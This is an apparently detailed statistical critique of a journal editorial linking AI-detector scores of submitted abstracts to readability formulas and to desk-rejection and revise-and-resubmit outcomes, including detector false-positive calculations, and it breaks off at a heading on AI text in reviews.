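Gartenberg and colleagues define nine measures in their appendix. Four are standard readability formulas, and the other five count features of style. The last column shows whether the editors found better or worse results for abstracts with higher AI scores when they compared papers from the same quarter and the same editor.

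| Measure | Calculation | Higher AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word | Worse |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade level | 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 | Worse |
| FOG index | 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables, ignoring endings such as -ing) | Worse |
| SMOG index | 1.043 × √(30 × words of three or more syllables per sentence) + 3.1291 | Worse |
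| Nominalization | Nouns ending in -tion, -ment, -ity and the like, per sentence | Worse |
| Jargon | Percentage of words matching a list of over 70 terms, such as "synergy" and "utilize" | Worse |
| Passive voice | Share of sentences with a form of "be" followed by a word ending in -ed, -en or -t | Better |
| Hedging | Expressions such as "might" and "it appears", per sentence | Better |
| Specificity | Points for numbers, statistics, methods and theory terms, minus points for vague words such as "various" | Better |

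The six bad results overlap because all four formulas depend on the length of sentences and words, and nominalizations are usually long words. One use of the seven-syllable word "conceptualization" worsens an abstract's result on five of the nine measures.

The style measures are also rough. Taken literally, the rule for passive voice would count "is important" and "is not" as passives. The specificity measure gives points for p-values and regressions, so an interview study can score low even if its claims are precise. The editors acknowledge that fewer hedges and passives could be a sign of overconfidence in academic writing, in which case two of the three changes counted as improvements might not have made the writing better.

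### Flesch Reading Ease on a 150-word abstract

The editors rely mostly on Flesch Reading Ease. Suppose an abstract has 150 words in six sentences, with 285 syllables. Its sentences average 25 words and its words average 1.9 syllables, so its score is:

206.835 − (1.015 × 25) − (84.6 × 1.9) = 20.7

Now suppose a chatbot rewrites the abstract with the same number of words and sentences but 315 syllables, or 2.1 per word:

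206.835 − (1.015 × 25) − (84.6 × 2.1) = 3.8

An extra 0.2 syllables per word lowers the abstract's score by 17 points. For longer sentences alone to lower it that much, the average sentence would have to grow from 25 words to almost 42.

A text's score can change this much without the text becoming harder to read. Writing "organization" instead of "firm" adds four syllables, and doing so eight times in this abstract would lower the score by about 18 points, but few readers of *Organization Science* would find it harder to read. A chatbot could lower the score just as much by piling up abstract nouns, which would slow most readers down.

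The editors report differences in standard deviations (SD) but do not say how many points one SD is. Their appendix gives a range of 19 SD between the lowest and highest scores, and their chart of the same scores covers about 300 points, so one SD is probably around 16 points. This is plausible for abstracts, since *An Analysis of the Readability of Public-Facing Information* found an SD of 16 in a set of PubMed abstracts about vaccination. If the estimate is right, a fall of 1.28 SD is about 20 points, equivalent to one extra syllable for every four words (derived figures).

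The lowest score, 12.9 SD below the mean, is probably due to a counting error. With words of ordinary length, an abstract could score that low only if it were a single sentence of more than 200 words, and the journal limits abstracts to 250 words. The program most likely failed to detect where sentences ended. One such abstract would lower the average of a month with 121 submissions by about 0.11 SD, so monthly medians would be more reliable than means.

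The score also depends on which program calculates it. In *A response to Granberg et al. (2024)*, Hengel (2024) compared two common readability programs on about 9,100 economics abstracts and found that one counted 12% more syllables per word than the other. For the abstract above, this would change the score by about 19 points (a derived figure), nearly as much as the journal's whole decline. Anyone repeating the study should therefore score old and new abstracts with the same program and avoid comparing raw scores with those in other studies.

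### How far readability fell

Gartenberg and colleagues found that the readability of submissions fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Readability had changed little from 2013 until ChatGPT's release, so nearly all of the fall came after the release. Reviews also became harder to read.

A change in who submits is unlikely to explain much of the decline. In the appendix, abstracts by teams from non-English-speaking countries scored only 0.086 SD lower than those by other teams in the same quarter, so even a complete shift to such teams would have lowered the average by only that much. A shift towards more technical topics could have had a larger effect, but the editors do not test for one.

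Other fields show a similar change. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analyzed about 639,000 preprint abstracts without a detector. They fitted a trend to the months before November 2022 and tested whether it changed afterwards. Readability began to fall faster in all four collections: artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology on arXiv, and medicine on medRxiv. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the change was larger at November 2022 than at the other dates they tried.

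Most of the decline came from longer words. Syllables per word explained 80% to 94% of the change in grade level on arXiv and 54% on medRxiv, while sentence length contributed little. Compared with the earlier trend, the extra syllables would have lowered Flesch scores by about ten points in artificial intelligence and two in medicine by January 2026 (derived figures). If one standard deviation at the journal is about 16 points, its abstracts changed roughly twice as much as those in artificial intelligence.

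The preprints also cast doubt on the claim that AI prose has "more complex sentence structures", which the journal's AI Task Force lists among its faults in a passage that Newport quotes. The nine measures include sentence length but not sentence structure. Hubarava and Ineichen used software that maps how the words in a sentence depend on each other. They found that the deepest nesting in abstracts, one sign of complexity, began to decline after 2022, even though words got longer.

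They don't claim that AI caused any of these changes, and in some fields readability had other reasons to fall. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that papers at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, had fallen to a Flesch score of 18.68 by 2026, but the conference had also removed its page limits in 2021. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) shows machine-learning papers getting harder to read from about 2015, with a steeper decline after 2022. *Organization Science* had no such decline before ChatGPT, so its later decline is easier to link to the chatbot's release. Something similar may have happened in finance, where a team led by Thomas Walther found, in 41,489 articles from 34 journals, that readability fell after ChatGPT's release, according to Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers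 Too, Says New Research*.

### How much of the fall comes from AI text

AI scores and Flesch scores have a correlation of about −0.4, so the AI score accounts for roughly 16% of the variation in readability. The average Flesch score falls steadily with each higher band of AI scores, reaching −1.27 SD for abstracts that score above 70%.

These averages allow a rough test of the editors' statement that heavily AI-generated submissions account for nearly all of the decline. Weighting each band by its number of papers gives a mean of −0.25 SD for all submissions after ChatGPT. The average for all submissions since 2013 is close to zero, so those before ChatGPT must have averaged about +0.13 SD. The average therefore fell by 0.38 SD between the two periods. The last column shows how much each band contributed to that fall.

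| AI score | Share of submissions after ChatGPT | Mean readability (SD) | Share of the average fall (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 58.4% | 0.04 | 14% |
| 15–30% | 16.4% | −0.33 | 20% |
| 30–70% | 15.2% | −0.61 | 30% |
| Above 70% | 10.0% | −1.27 | 37% |

Abstracts scoring above 30% make up a quarter of the submissions but account for about two-thirds of the fall, which is still less than "nearly all". Including the 15–30% band raises the share to 86%. Abstracts in the lowest band were only slightly harder to read than those from before ChatGPT.

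But 0.38 SD is far less than the reported fall of 1.28 SD, partly because it is an average over 39 months, and AI text was much more common by the end of that period. Suppose that only 30% of abstracts were in the lowest band by January 2026, as Newport's figure suggests, and that the rest were split among the other three bands in the usual proportions. With the band averages above, that month's mean would be −0.45 SD, or 0.58 SD below the average before ChatGPT. The shift of papers from lower to higher bands would then explain less than half of the reported fall. To explain all of it, nearly every abstract in January 2026 would have had to score above 70%.

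Some of the gap is probably noise. With around 100 abstracts in each month, the difference between two monthly averages has a margin of error of about ±0.28 SD (a derived figure). January 2021 also seems to have been unusually readable. The editors' chart runs from −1 to 1, so if both months fit on it, January 2021 was at least 0.28 SD above the long-run mean. Comparing all of 2021 with all of 2025 would give a more reliable figure, and probably a smaller one.

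Readability may also have declined within the bands. The published averages combine abstracts from 2023 with abstracts from 2026, and newer models may write denser text than older ones. Even the lowest band could have declined, either because it contains more AI text that Pangram missed or because people writing without AI changed their style. For the January 2026 average to reach −1, abstracts in each band would have to be about 0.55 SD less readable than the band's average over the whole period (a derived figure). That is a large change, and the editors do not report any band's readability over time.

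A third possibility is that the two sets of figures use different scales. The editors say they standardized the scores in their chart on all submissions since 2013, but they do not say this about the band averages. If they standardized those on the scored papers from 2021 onwards, the 2,022 papers from before ChatGPT would have to average +0.58 for the overall mean to be zero. The fall to January 2026 would then be about 1.03 SD, close enough to 1.28 for noise to explain the difference. But the lowest band would also have fallen by 0.54 SD, and abstracts that Pangram classifies as human would account for 38% of the average decline (derived figures). This would make the case for AI as the main cause much weaker. The editors could resolve this by publishing the average readability of each band in each year.

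Comparing abstracts by the same author gives better evidence that AI text is harder to read. Without adjustment, abstracts with an AI score of 1 have Flesch scores 1.36 SD lower than those with a score of 0. When Gartenberg and colleagues compare abstracts by the same author and adjust for the quarter, the difference is 0.95 SD. About 70% of the association remains, so the association cannot arise mainly because people who write dense prose are more likely to use AI. If an author submits one abstract with an AI score of 0.05 and another with a score of 0.80, the second would have a Flesch score 0.71 SD lower on average (derived from the 0.95 SD estimate).

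*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same association in US research funding, where proposals and awards with more signs of AI writing had lower Flesch scores. This comparison and the journal's have the same problem, because both depend on estimates of how much AI the authors used.

### Whether Pangram and Flesch react to the same words

Pangram learned from examples which wording is typical of AI. If that wording includes long words and nominalizations, a dense abstract might get a high AI score because it is dense. The correlation between AI scores and readability would then be partly circular. Comparing papers by the same author would not fix this, because an author's denser abstracts would get higher AI scores even if a chatbot wrote none of them.

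Abstracts from before ChatGPT rule out an extreme version of this problem, in which long words alone produce a high AI score. If their readability roughly followed a bell curve, about 8% of the 2,022 scored abstracts, or some 160, were at least as hard to read as the average abstract in the top band is now (a derived figure). At most one of the 2,022 had an AI score above 70%.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* also gives some reassurance. It tested which of 14 features reliably distinguished human from AI-generated texts. The best were lexical diversity, which reflects how varied a text's vocabulary is, and entropy, which reflects how evenly the text uses its words. Readability and the share of long words were not consistently useful. But these results come from simple statistical classifiers, and a neural network such as Pangram may use other features.

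AI-edited text is more of a concern because its most informative feature was lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content, unlike "of" and "the". Dense noun phrases raise this proportion. For example, "user interface adaptation" has fewer small words than "the adaptation of the interface to the user". A detector that responds to such compression would tend to give the less readable of two abstracts a higher score, even if a chatbot had edited both equally. This could exaggerate the differences between the middle bands without creating the overall pattern.

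The editors could check for circularity with data they already have. About 109 abstracts from the placebo period scored above 15%, nearly all by mistake. If these were no harder to read than the other abstracts from the same years, the risk would be small. If they were much harder, the editors could estimate how far Pangram's tendency to flag hard-to-read text inflates the link between AI use and readability.

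### Whether a low Flesch score means bad writing

Jana Thiel, an associate professor at EDHEC Business School, argues in *In defense of more and better AI* (Thiel, 2026) that Flesch Reading Ease reflects an Anglo-American preference for short sentences, common words and linear arguments. Scholars trained in German philosophy or at the French grandes écoles may write prose that scores badly but has intellectual substance. She thinks the score can predict how easily an idea will spread among readers with Anglo-American tastes, but that anyone who calls the AI-assisted papers worse must also examine their ideas.

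The journal's data offer little support for her cultural argument. If other traditions produced much lower scores, teams working outside English-speaking countries should score far lower, but the difference is only 0.086 SD. The true difference could be larger, because those teams may have adapted to the journal's style and the editors infer language from where people work. It would still have to be many times larger to match the 1.31 SD gap between the top and bottom bands. The formula also cannot detect a linear argument or the active voice, since it uses only sentence and word length.

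Her point about substance is harder to dismiss. The editorial's reviewers had already suggested that the measures were poor proxies for writing quality, that bad writing reflected on the authors and not the AI, or that AI helped only non-native speakers. In an endnote, Gartenberg and colleagues reply that all the traditional measures get worse with AI use, while the field strongly expects the opposite, and they leave the mismatch for others to explore. Their reply does not answer the objection, because formulas built from the same counts will agree with each other whether or not they measure good writing.

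*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) notes two older criticisms of using readability formulas on scientific text: that long words and sentences are often appropriate, and that surface counts cannot capture how easy a text is to read. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Hengel cites studies from the 1950s to the 1970s in which Flesch scores were among the best predictors of how well adults understood what they read. She adds that in her own work on economics abstracts, she never assumed that readability predicts scientific quality.

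More recent tests on scientific material are less favorable to readability formulas. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch Reading Ease correlated with the ratings at 0.29, FOG at 0.21 and Flesch–Kincaid at 0.16. With only 60 summaries, the true correlation for Flesch could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5 (calculated from the reported correlation and sample size). One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained it as a serious lung disease. Readers found this summary fairly easy, but most formulas scored it as college level or harder. Language models did better than any formula, with correlations of up to 0.56.

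Those summaries were for the general public. Studies of experts reading academic prose are rare, but Armstrong (1980) ran one in the journal's field, reported in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*. He wrote easier versions of the conclusions of four management papers, and harder versions of two of them, while trying to keep the content the same. Thirty-two management professors rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

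| Source of the passage | Easy version | Original | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The professors rated the easy versions lowest in all four cases. Armstrong concluded that unclear writing impresses academics, though he called the support modest. But his table shows that the professors also rated the originals above the difficult versions, so they may have preferred their field's normal style to prose that was unusually simple or unusually dense. Either way, a higher readability score did not improve their opinion of the research.

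Better writing can still improve that opinion. Jan Feld and two colleagues had editors improve the language of papers by economics PhD students, then asked 30 economists to judge five edited and five unedited papers each, with no economist seeing both versions of a paper. The economists rated the edited papers as higher in quality and were more likely to accept them for a conference. They spent less than eight minutes on each paper, much like an editor screening submissions. Writing experts also scored the edited versions 0.6 standard deviations higher for writing, according to Conversable Economist's *better writing is perceived as better thinking* (2024). So experts respond to good writing, but Armstrong's results suggest that they do not judge it by the length of words and sentences.

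The meaning of a low score may also depend on whether the author used AI. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the complexity of preprints with whether they later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI writing, but with worse outcomes among AI-assisted papers. The researchers conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak work. Their data show only an association, but the association is a good reason not to treat Flesch scores as a general measure of quality. Before ChatGPT, a dense abstract may have been a mildly good sign because the author usually had complicated things to say, but now a chatbot can write dense prose for any paper.

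## AI scores and editorial decisions

Readability formulas don't measure the quality of a paper's ideas, which editors and reviewers judge. Gartenberg and colleagues therefore use the journal's decisions as a second measure of quality. They compare desk rejections and R&Rs across the four bands.

This measure covers more than a Flesch score does, but it may itself depend on whether a paper looks AI-written. The editors consider it unlikely that anyone at the journal rejected papers for that reason during these years, which is more plausible for 2023 than for 2025. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, writes that three reputable journals recently asked him to review papers that he could tell, without a detector, were largely or substantially AI-generated. If editors at Organization Science also recognized chatbot prose and held it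 against the paper, their decisions partly reflect their dislike of it. The editors could check whether the link between AI scores and rejection grew stronger over time.

### Outcomes in each band

The table covers first submissions after ChatGPT's release. The last row is derived.

| | Below 15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk rejection rate | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
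| R&R rate | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Sent to review | 1,550 | 471 | 310 | 144 |
| Rejected after review | 1,124 | 312 | 222 | 83 |
| R&Rs | 329 | 101 | 40 | 15 |
| Neither outcome recorded | 97 | 58 | 48 | 46 |

Outcomes are clearly worse above 30%. Gartenberg and colleagues write that desk rejection rates are nearly 30 percentage points higher above this line than below it, a relative increase of 60% to 80%. Their own counts give a smaller gap of 19 points, a relative increase of 45% (derived figures). Editors desk rejected 1,504 of the 3,525 papers below the line (42.7%) and 736 of the 1,190 above it (61.8%). The published numbers fit a comparison of the top band alone with each of the two lowest bands, which gives gaps of 26 and 31 points.

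Papers in the 15–30% band did slightly better than those in the lowest band. The editors say the difference in R&R rates could easily be chance, and they describe outcomes below 30% as indistinguishable. But chance alone would produce the difference in desk rejection rates only about one time in sixty (a derived figure). The editors suggest that authors in the 15–30% band may use AI as a helper and keep control of the writing, or that they may differ in other ways, such as their topics. Either way, outcomes do not worsen consistently as scores rise.

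The journal can still reject a paper after inviting a revision, so the R&R rates are not acceptance rates. Some readers have confused the two. Newport, for example, writes that the journal ultimately accepts 3.2% of high-AI papers and 12% of low-AI papers.

The 3.2% is also provisional. Of the 144 papers above 70% that went to review, editors rejected 83 and invited revisions of 15, leaving 46 with neither outcome. Most of these are probably still under review, since heavily AI-written papers are more common towards the end of the data. Some may not have reached reviewers at all. In every band, the number sent to review equals the total minus the desk rejections, so it would include any paper still waiting for a deputy editor.

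The R&R rate of 3.2% counts all 46 reviewed papers without an outcome as failures. If editors invite them at the same rate as the band's other reviewed papers (15 of 98), the R&R rate will rise to 4.7%. Inviting all 46 would raise it to 12.9%, about the same as in the low bands, but nothing suggests this will happen. In the lowest band, where only 6% of reviewed papers lack an outcome, the same-rate adjustment raises the R&R rate from 11.9% to 12.7%. The gap between the bands therefore remains after the adjustment, but its exact size is uncertain.

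Among reviewed papers with a recorded decision, editors invited revisions of 23% of papers in the lowest band, 24% in the next, and 15% in each of the upper two (derived figures). Papers above 70% have a lower overall R&R rate than those in the 30–70% band because editors desk-rejected more of them and more of them are still undecided.

The editors' overall rejection rates, by contrast, understate the difference between the bands because they count undecided papers as not rejected. The rates are 84.6% for the lowest band and 87.1% for the highest. Leaving out the undecided papers gives 87.6% and 96.5% (derived figures), which is closer to the editors' phrase "near-universal rejection rates". But these figures probably exaggerate the difference. A desk rejection normally takes less time than a review, so recent papers that already have a decision are disproportionately desk rejections. It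 would be better to count only papers submitted early enough for their reviews to be finished.

### Adjusting for when authors submit and where they work

High-scoring papers mostly arrived late in the period, when editors were rejecting more papers of every kind. Counts in the appendix imply that the journal desk rejected about a third of submissions before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, it desk rejected 43.7% of papers even in the lowest AI-score band. Gartenberg and colleagues use regressions to adjust for this and other differences. The coefficient in the table is the change in the probability of desk rejection as the AI score goes from 0 to 1.

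| Adjusted for | AI score coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| Readability and quarter of submission | 0.266 | 0.025 |
| The same, plus whether the whole team works outside English-speaking countries | 0.187 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus the editor | 0.188 | 0.021 |

The association between AI score and desk rejection shrinks most when the regression adjusts for where the team works. Teams from non-English-speaking countries use more AI, and editors desk reject their papers far more often. A regression that leaves out location attributes some of those rejections to AI. After all adjustments, a paper scoring 0.80 is 14 percentage points more likely to be desk rejected than one scoring 0.05 (a derived figure).

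Readability explains little of the difference in desk rejections between AI-score bands. A submission whose abstract is one standard deviation harder to read is 2.3 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected. Abstracts in the top band are 1.31 standard deviations less readable than those in the lowest, which accounts for about three points of the 26-point gap between the two bands (derived figures).

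The editors conclude that papers with high AI scores have quality problems beyond poor writing. This is plausible, but the regression adjusts only for a Flesch readability score. An editor who rejects an abstract for being vague or repetitive is objecting to the writing, but that rejection would count in the regression as evidence of a deeper problem.

### Comparing papers by the same author

None of these adjustments accounts for how good a researcher is. In the appendix, Gartenberg and colleagues therefore add author fixed effects, which compare each author's papers with one another, using 2,447 submissions whose first authors had sent the journal at least two papers. In this group, the AI coefficient for desk rejection falls from 0.252 without the fixed effects to 0.055 with them (standard error 0.058) and is no longer statistically significant. The coefficient for rejection at any stage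 falls from 0.139 to 0.038, which is also not significant.

Thiel thinks this result, which the editors discuss in an endnote, could have been the headline. In her reading, AI use itself makes no difference to rejection, and the link between them comes from who uses AI heavily. For example, one researcher might write everything with a chatbot and have 70% of their papers desk rejected, while another never uses one and has 30% desk rejected. Comparing them would link AI text to rejection, even if changing how they write would not affect either researcher's rate. Thiel concludes that recommendations to reduce AI use may miss the main cause.

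She goes too far when she says that the effect "disappears entirely". The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about −0.06 to 0.17 (derived figures). If an author submits one abstract scoring 0.05 and another scoring 0.80, the second could be anywhere from 4 percentage points less likely to 13 points more likely to get a desk rejection. The upper end is close to the 14 points in the main regression. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with one that would matter to an author. They are not compatible with the original coefficient of 0.252, so differences between authors probably explain a good part of the link in this group.

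Errors in the AI score could also hide an effect. Two papers by the same person often differ little in how much AI the author used, so detector error makes up a larger part of the difference between their scores and pulls the coefficient towards zero. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the link between AI scores and readability shrank much less in a similar test. About 70% of that link remained when the editors compared papers by the same author, against 22% (a derived figure) of the link with desk rejection. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different samples.

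Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of AI text. A researcher may write up their best idea by hand and use a chatbot to write up a neglected project. Author fixed effects control for stable differences between researchers, but not for differences in quality between one researcher's papers.

The editors similarly say in their endnote that the regressions cannot separate the effect of AI from other influences, because authors may turn to AI when a paper is weak, and editors who know an author's name may be judging the person. They add that the journal receives too many AI-written submissions whatever the explanation.

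That last argument depends on whether authors would have submitted fewer papers without AI. If they would have submitted the same weak papers in their own prose, the editors would have had just as many to reject. The evidence on submission volume does not settle this. Newport's conclusion that these tools lead to worse outcomes for the field assumes that AI made the papers worse, but comparing editorial decisions on papers by the same author gives little support for that.

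### Teams from non-English-speaking countries

The editors claim that AI does not help teams from non-English-speaking countries and may hurt them. To test this, they add an interaction term to the regressions, which measures how much the AI coefficient differs between these teams and others. For desk decisions, the difference is −0.006 (standard error 0.044), so higher AI scores are associated with more desk rejections to about the same extent in both groups.

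After review, the difference is −0.143 (standard error 0.066), which is significant at the 5% level. The coefficient is 0.108 − 0.143 = −0.035 for teams from non-English-speaking countries and 0.108 for other teams. The table shows probabilities for typical papers, all derived from the two regressions.

| Team and outcome | AI score of 0 | AI score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Other teams, desk rejection | 28.2% | 43.5% |
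| Non-English-speaking countries, desk rejection | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Other teams, rejection after review | 69.4% | 78.0% |
| Non-English-speaking countries, rejection after review | 79.3% | 76.5% |

Among papers under review, a high AI score is associated with worse outcomes for other teams but not for these. When reviewed papers contain no AI text, these teams' rejection rate is 9.9 percentage points higher than other teams'. At a score of about 0.7, the two rates are equal. Gartenberg and colleagues say only that AI does not hurt these teams a second time. That fairly describes these teams' own rejection rate, which barely changes with the score. But the summary that AI "is not leveling the playing field" leaves out that the gap in rejection rates among reviewed papers closes as scores rise.

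This does not show that AI helped them. Editors desk-reject most of these teams' papers, so the high-scoring ones that reach reviewers may be unusually strong. The regression also appears to count papers still awaiting a decision as not rejected, which would make recent, high-scoring papers look more successful than they are. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about −0.27 to −0.01.

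High-scoring papers from these teams still did worse over both stages combined. Multiplying the probabilities in the table implies that about 8.2% of their papers with a score of 0 would avoid rejection, compared with 5.8% of those scoring 0.80. The editors are therefore right that the data show no overall benefit. They have less evidence that AI hurts these teams, because they do not compare papers by the same author within this group. In the full sample, that comparison removed most of the link between AI scores and outcomes.

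Where a submission's authors work matters more for desk rejection than its AI score. At the same AI score and readability, a team based entirely outside English-speaking countries is 32 percentage points more likely to get a desk rejection. Thiel calls this a key finding that deserves a closer look and suspects a clash of writing cultures. The editors also mention style as a possible reason, along with topic, theory and methods. The small difference in Flesch scores between the groups would account for only about 0.2 percentage points of the gap (a derived figure). Bias is also a possible explanation.

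If chatbots helped these authors overcome a language barrier, the 32-point gap should have narrowed after November 2022. The main regressions can't show whether it did, because they combine submissions from 2021 to 2026 and estimate a single gap for the whole period. Gartenberg and colleagues could test this more directly by estimating the gap separately for each year.

### What became of rejected and published papers

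The editors also checked whether other journals had published the papers they rejected. If many of the high-scoring ones had been published elsewhere, Organization Science might have been too strict with them. The editors report that they found none of the rejected papers with scores above 70% in a top or otherwise selective journal.

They contradict themselves about which papers were most likely to be published in any journal. They first write that it was papers scoring below 15%, but two sentences later they say it was papers scoring above 70%, at 1.9% against 0.8%. Perhaps the first statement refers to the number of publications and the second to the rate. These rates give about 33 publications among the 4,180 rejected papers in the lowest band and 8 among the 412 in the highest (derived figures).

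Eight papers are too few for firm conclusions, and the search probably missed many others. The editors suggest that most rejected papers are still under review elsewhere, but this can hardly be true of those rejected in 2021. Authors often change a paper's title and abstract before trying another journal, which makes the published version hard to find. Rejected papers in the lowest band have also had more time to be published, on average, because nearly half of them date from before ChatGPT, while essentially all of those in the top band came later. A fair comparison would follow papers rejected in the same year for the same number of months. The data support only the editors' weaker conclusion that some heavily AI-written papers are eventually published.

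Organization Science has published little AI text so far. Nearly all its published abstracts fall into the lowest band, and a few score between 15% and 30%. The editors find this reassuring and see it as a sign of how much work goes into filtering submissions.

The AI scores of the journal's published papers may soon rise. Of the 485 papers that editors invited authors to revise after ChatGPT's release, 156 (32%) scored above 15% and 55 (11%) scored above 30% (derived figures). Among all submissions in the same period, the shares were 42% and 25%. Editors' decisions therefore cut the share above 30% by more than half, but many papers with AI text are still on their way to publication, unless the journal rejects them later or their authors rewrite the abstracts.

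### Using scores on individual papers

The editors suggest that journals could use detectors to flag papers for closer scrutiny before asking reviewers to spend time on them. In the follow-up essay, they call this use of detectors "a first line". They oppose automatic desk rejection based on AI scores, which they call premature and likely to encourage gaming. In practice, the difference between flagging a paper and rejecting it automatically may be small for a deputy editor with 250 manuscripts a year.

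How many flags would be false alarms depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of submissions that really contain AI text. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 200 of them with AI text, and the detector catches 80% of those. At the 15% cut-off, where the false positive rate was about 5% in the placebo period, the detector flags 160 papers correctly and 40 of the 800 human-written ones by mistake. One flag in five is then a false alarm:

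40 / (160 + 40) = 20%

The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates. It also adds two false positive rates, the 0.5% for the 30% cut-off and the 0.05% that Pangram reports for biomedical papers. All the calculations assume that the detector catches 80% of AI text, although it would catch less at a higher cut-off. The shares in the table are derived from these rates.

| Share of papers with AI text | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 0.05% |
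|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 8.6% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.6% | 0.3% | Below 0.1% |

In early 2023, when few authors used AI, about half of the flags at the 15% line could have been wrong. At early 2026 levels of AI use, nearly all would be right. This improvement comes entirely from the spread of AI text, since the detector's error rates, including a human author's risk of a false alarm, are the same in every row. With about 1,450 submissions a year, 40% of them containing AI text, the journal would wrongly flag about 44 human-written papers a year at the 15% line and four at the 30% line (derived figures).

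But the editors want to find bad papers, and a correct flag shows only that a paper probably contains AI text. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, works through this problem with three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing themselves. Type B authors leave much of both to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas and get AI to write them up. A good detector rarely flags type A, but it flags types B and C equally often, so the probability that a flagged paper comes from type B is approximately:

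P(B | flag) ≈ p_B / (p_B + p_C)

Here p_B and p_C are the shares of types B and C among all authors. If 40% of authors are type A, 40% type B and 20% type C, the probability is two-thirds, and a third of the flagged papers contain an author's own ideas. A more accurate detector would not change this.

Whether to reject flagged papers then depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Jessica writes c_FP for the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and c_FN for the cost of letting an unacceptable one through. Rejection makes sense if:

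P(B | flag) > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If wrongly rejecting a paper is twice as bad as wrongly accepting one, the threshold is two-thirds, which is exactly the probability in the example. If the share of type C authors rises to 25% and type A falls to 35%, the probability drops to 62%, and the flag alone is no longer enough to justify rejection. She made up these shares to illustrate the argument, and nobody knows the real ones.

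The journal's decisions allow a rough version of the same calculation. If it had automatically rejected every paper scoring above 70%, editors would have had 473 fewer papers to read and reviewers up to 144 fewer. The journal would also have lost at least 15 papers that editors thought worth revising. Editors rejected 412 papers in this band, and dividing 412 by 15 gives about 27 rejections for each invitation to revise. By Jessica's rule, automatic rejection would make sense only if losing a promising paper were less than 27 times as bad as handling an unpromising one. Her ratio of two to one is far too low for such a selective journal, because it would also justify rejecting the lowest-scoring band unread.

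Screening out submissions that scored above 30% would have excluded at least 55 promising papers. Nearly all of these would have been papers that Pangram correctly identified as containing AI text, because only about 15 of the 1,190 papers above that threshold are likely to be false positives.

The score is also a weak guide to a single paper's prospects. The score and readability together account for 3.4% of the variation in desk rejections. Even among papers scoring above 70%, about three in ten avoided desk rejection.

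Scoring only the abstract adds another risk. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), deBoer reports that Pangram classified a 300-word section of one of his essays as 100% AI-written, but the whole essay of about 5,000 words as 100% human. He says he used no AI. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those as human too. This is a single case, but the section was only slightly longer than an abstract. A journal should at least score the full manuscript before it acts on a flag.

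The organizers of NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, did use Pangram to screen submissions. Their track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the text largely themselves. The organizers scored 969 full papers by the share of text windows that Pangram flagged as AI-generated. They desk rejected 178, normally without appeal. Of these, 77 had at least 90% of their windows flagged. The other 101 had lower scores but also further evidence against them, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI. For another 123 papers, the organizers asked the authors to prove with earlier drafts that the ideas were their own and that they had checked AI's edits.

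Organization Science took more precautions than scoring an abstract would allow. With Pangram's default windows, every window was flagged in 273 papers, so the journal switched to windows of about 100 words to locate AI text more precisely. This made the detector less sensitive. Of ten papers written by ChatGPT, all had at least 90% of their windows flagged at the default size, but only seven did with the shorter windows. As a control, the journal scored 159 papers from a 2022 conference with the default windows, and none had half or more of its windows flagged. With a sample this small, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2% (a derived figure), though it is probably much lower at the stricter cut-offs.

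NeurIPS was enforcing a rule about who writes the text, so a correct flag was evidence of a violation. Organization Science's editors want to judge whether the research is good, so they would still have to read the paper. Munger argues that editors should reject bad AI-written papers because they are bad. But he also reports that all three papers he was asked to review had missing or incomplete disclosures of AI use, and that the journals told him they would not act on the problem.

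Even if the score were only a flag, papers by teams from non-English-speaking countries would get extra scrutiny more often, because they are more likely to score above 30%. These teams already have a much higher desk rejection rate. Thiel fears this kind of triage would reproduce the cultural barriers these authors already face. Authors would also have a reason to rewrite their text until it passed, which, as Jessica points out, takes effort without improving the research.

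The journal could test whether the scores help by showing them to deputy editors for a randomly chosen half of submissions. If the scores helped, editors would spend less time on weak papers without rejecting more of the papers that reviewers would have liked. To check whether editors were rejecting more of those papers, the journal would have to send a random sample of flagged papers to review regardless of the deputy editor's decision. The half without visible scores would also give the journal a set of decisions that the detector had not influenced, which it would not have if editors saw every score.

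## AI text in the reviews

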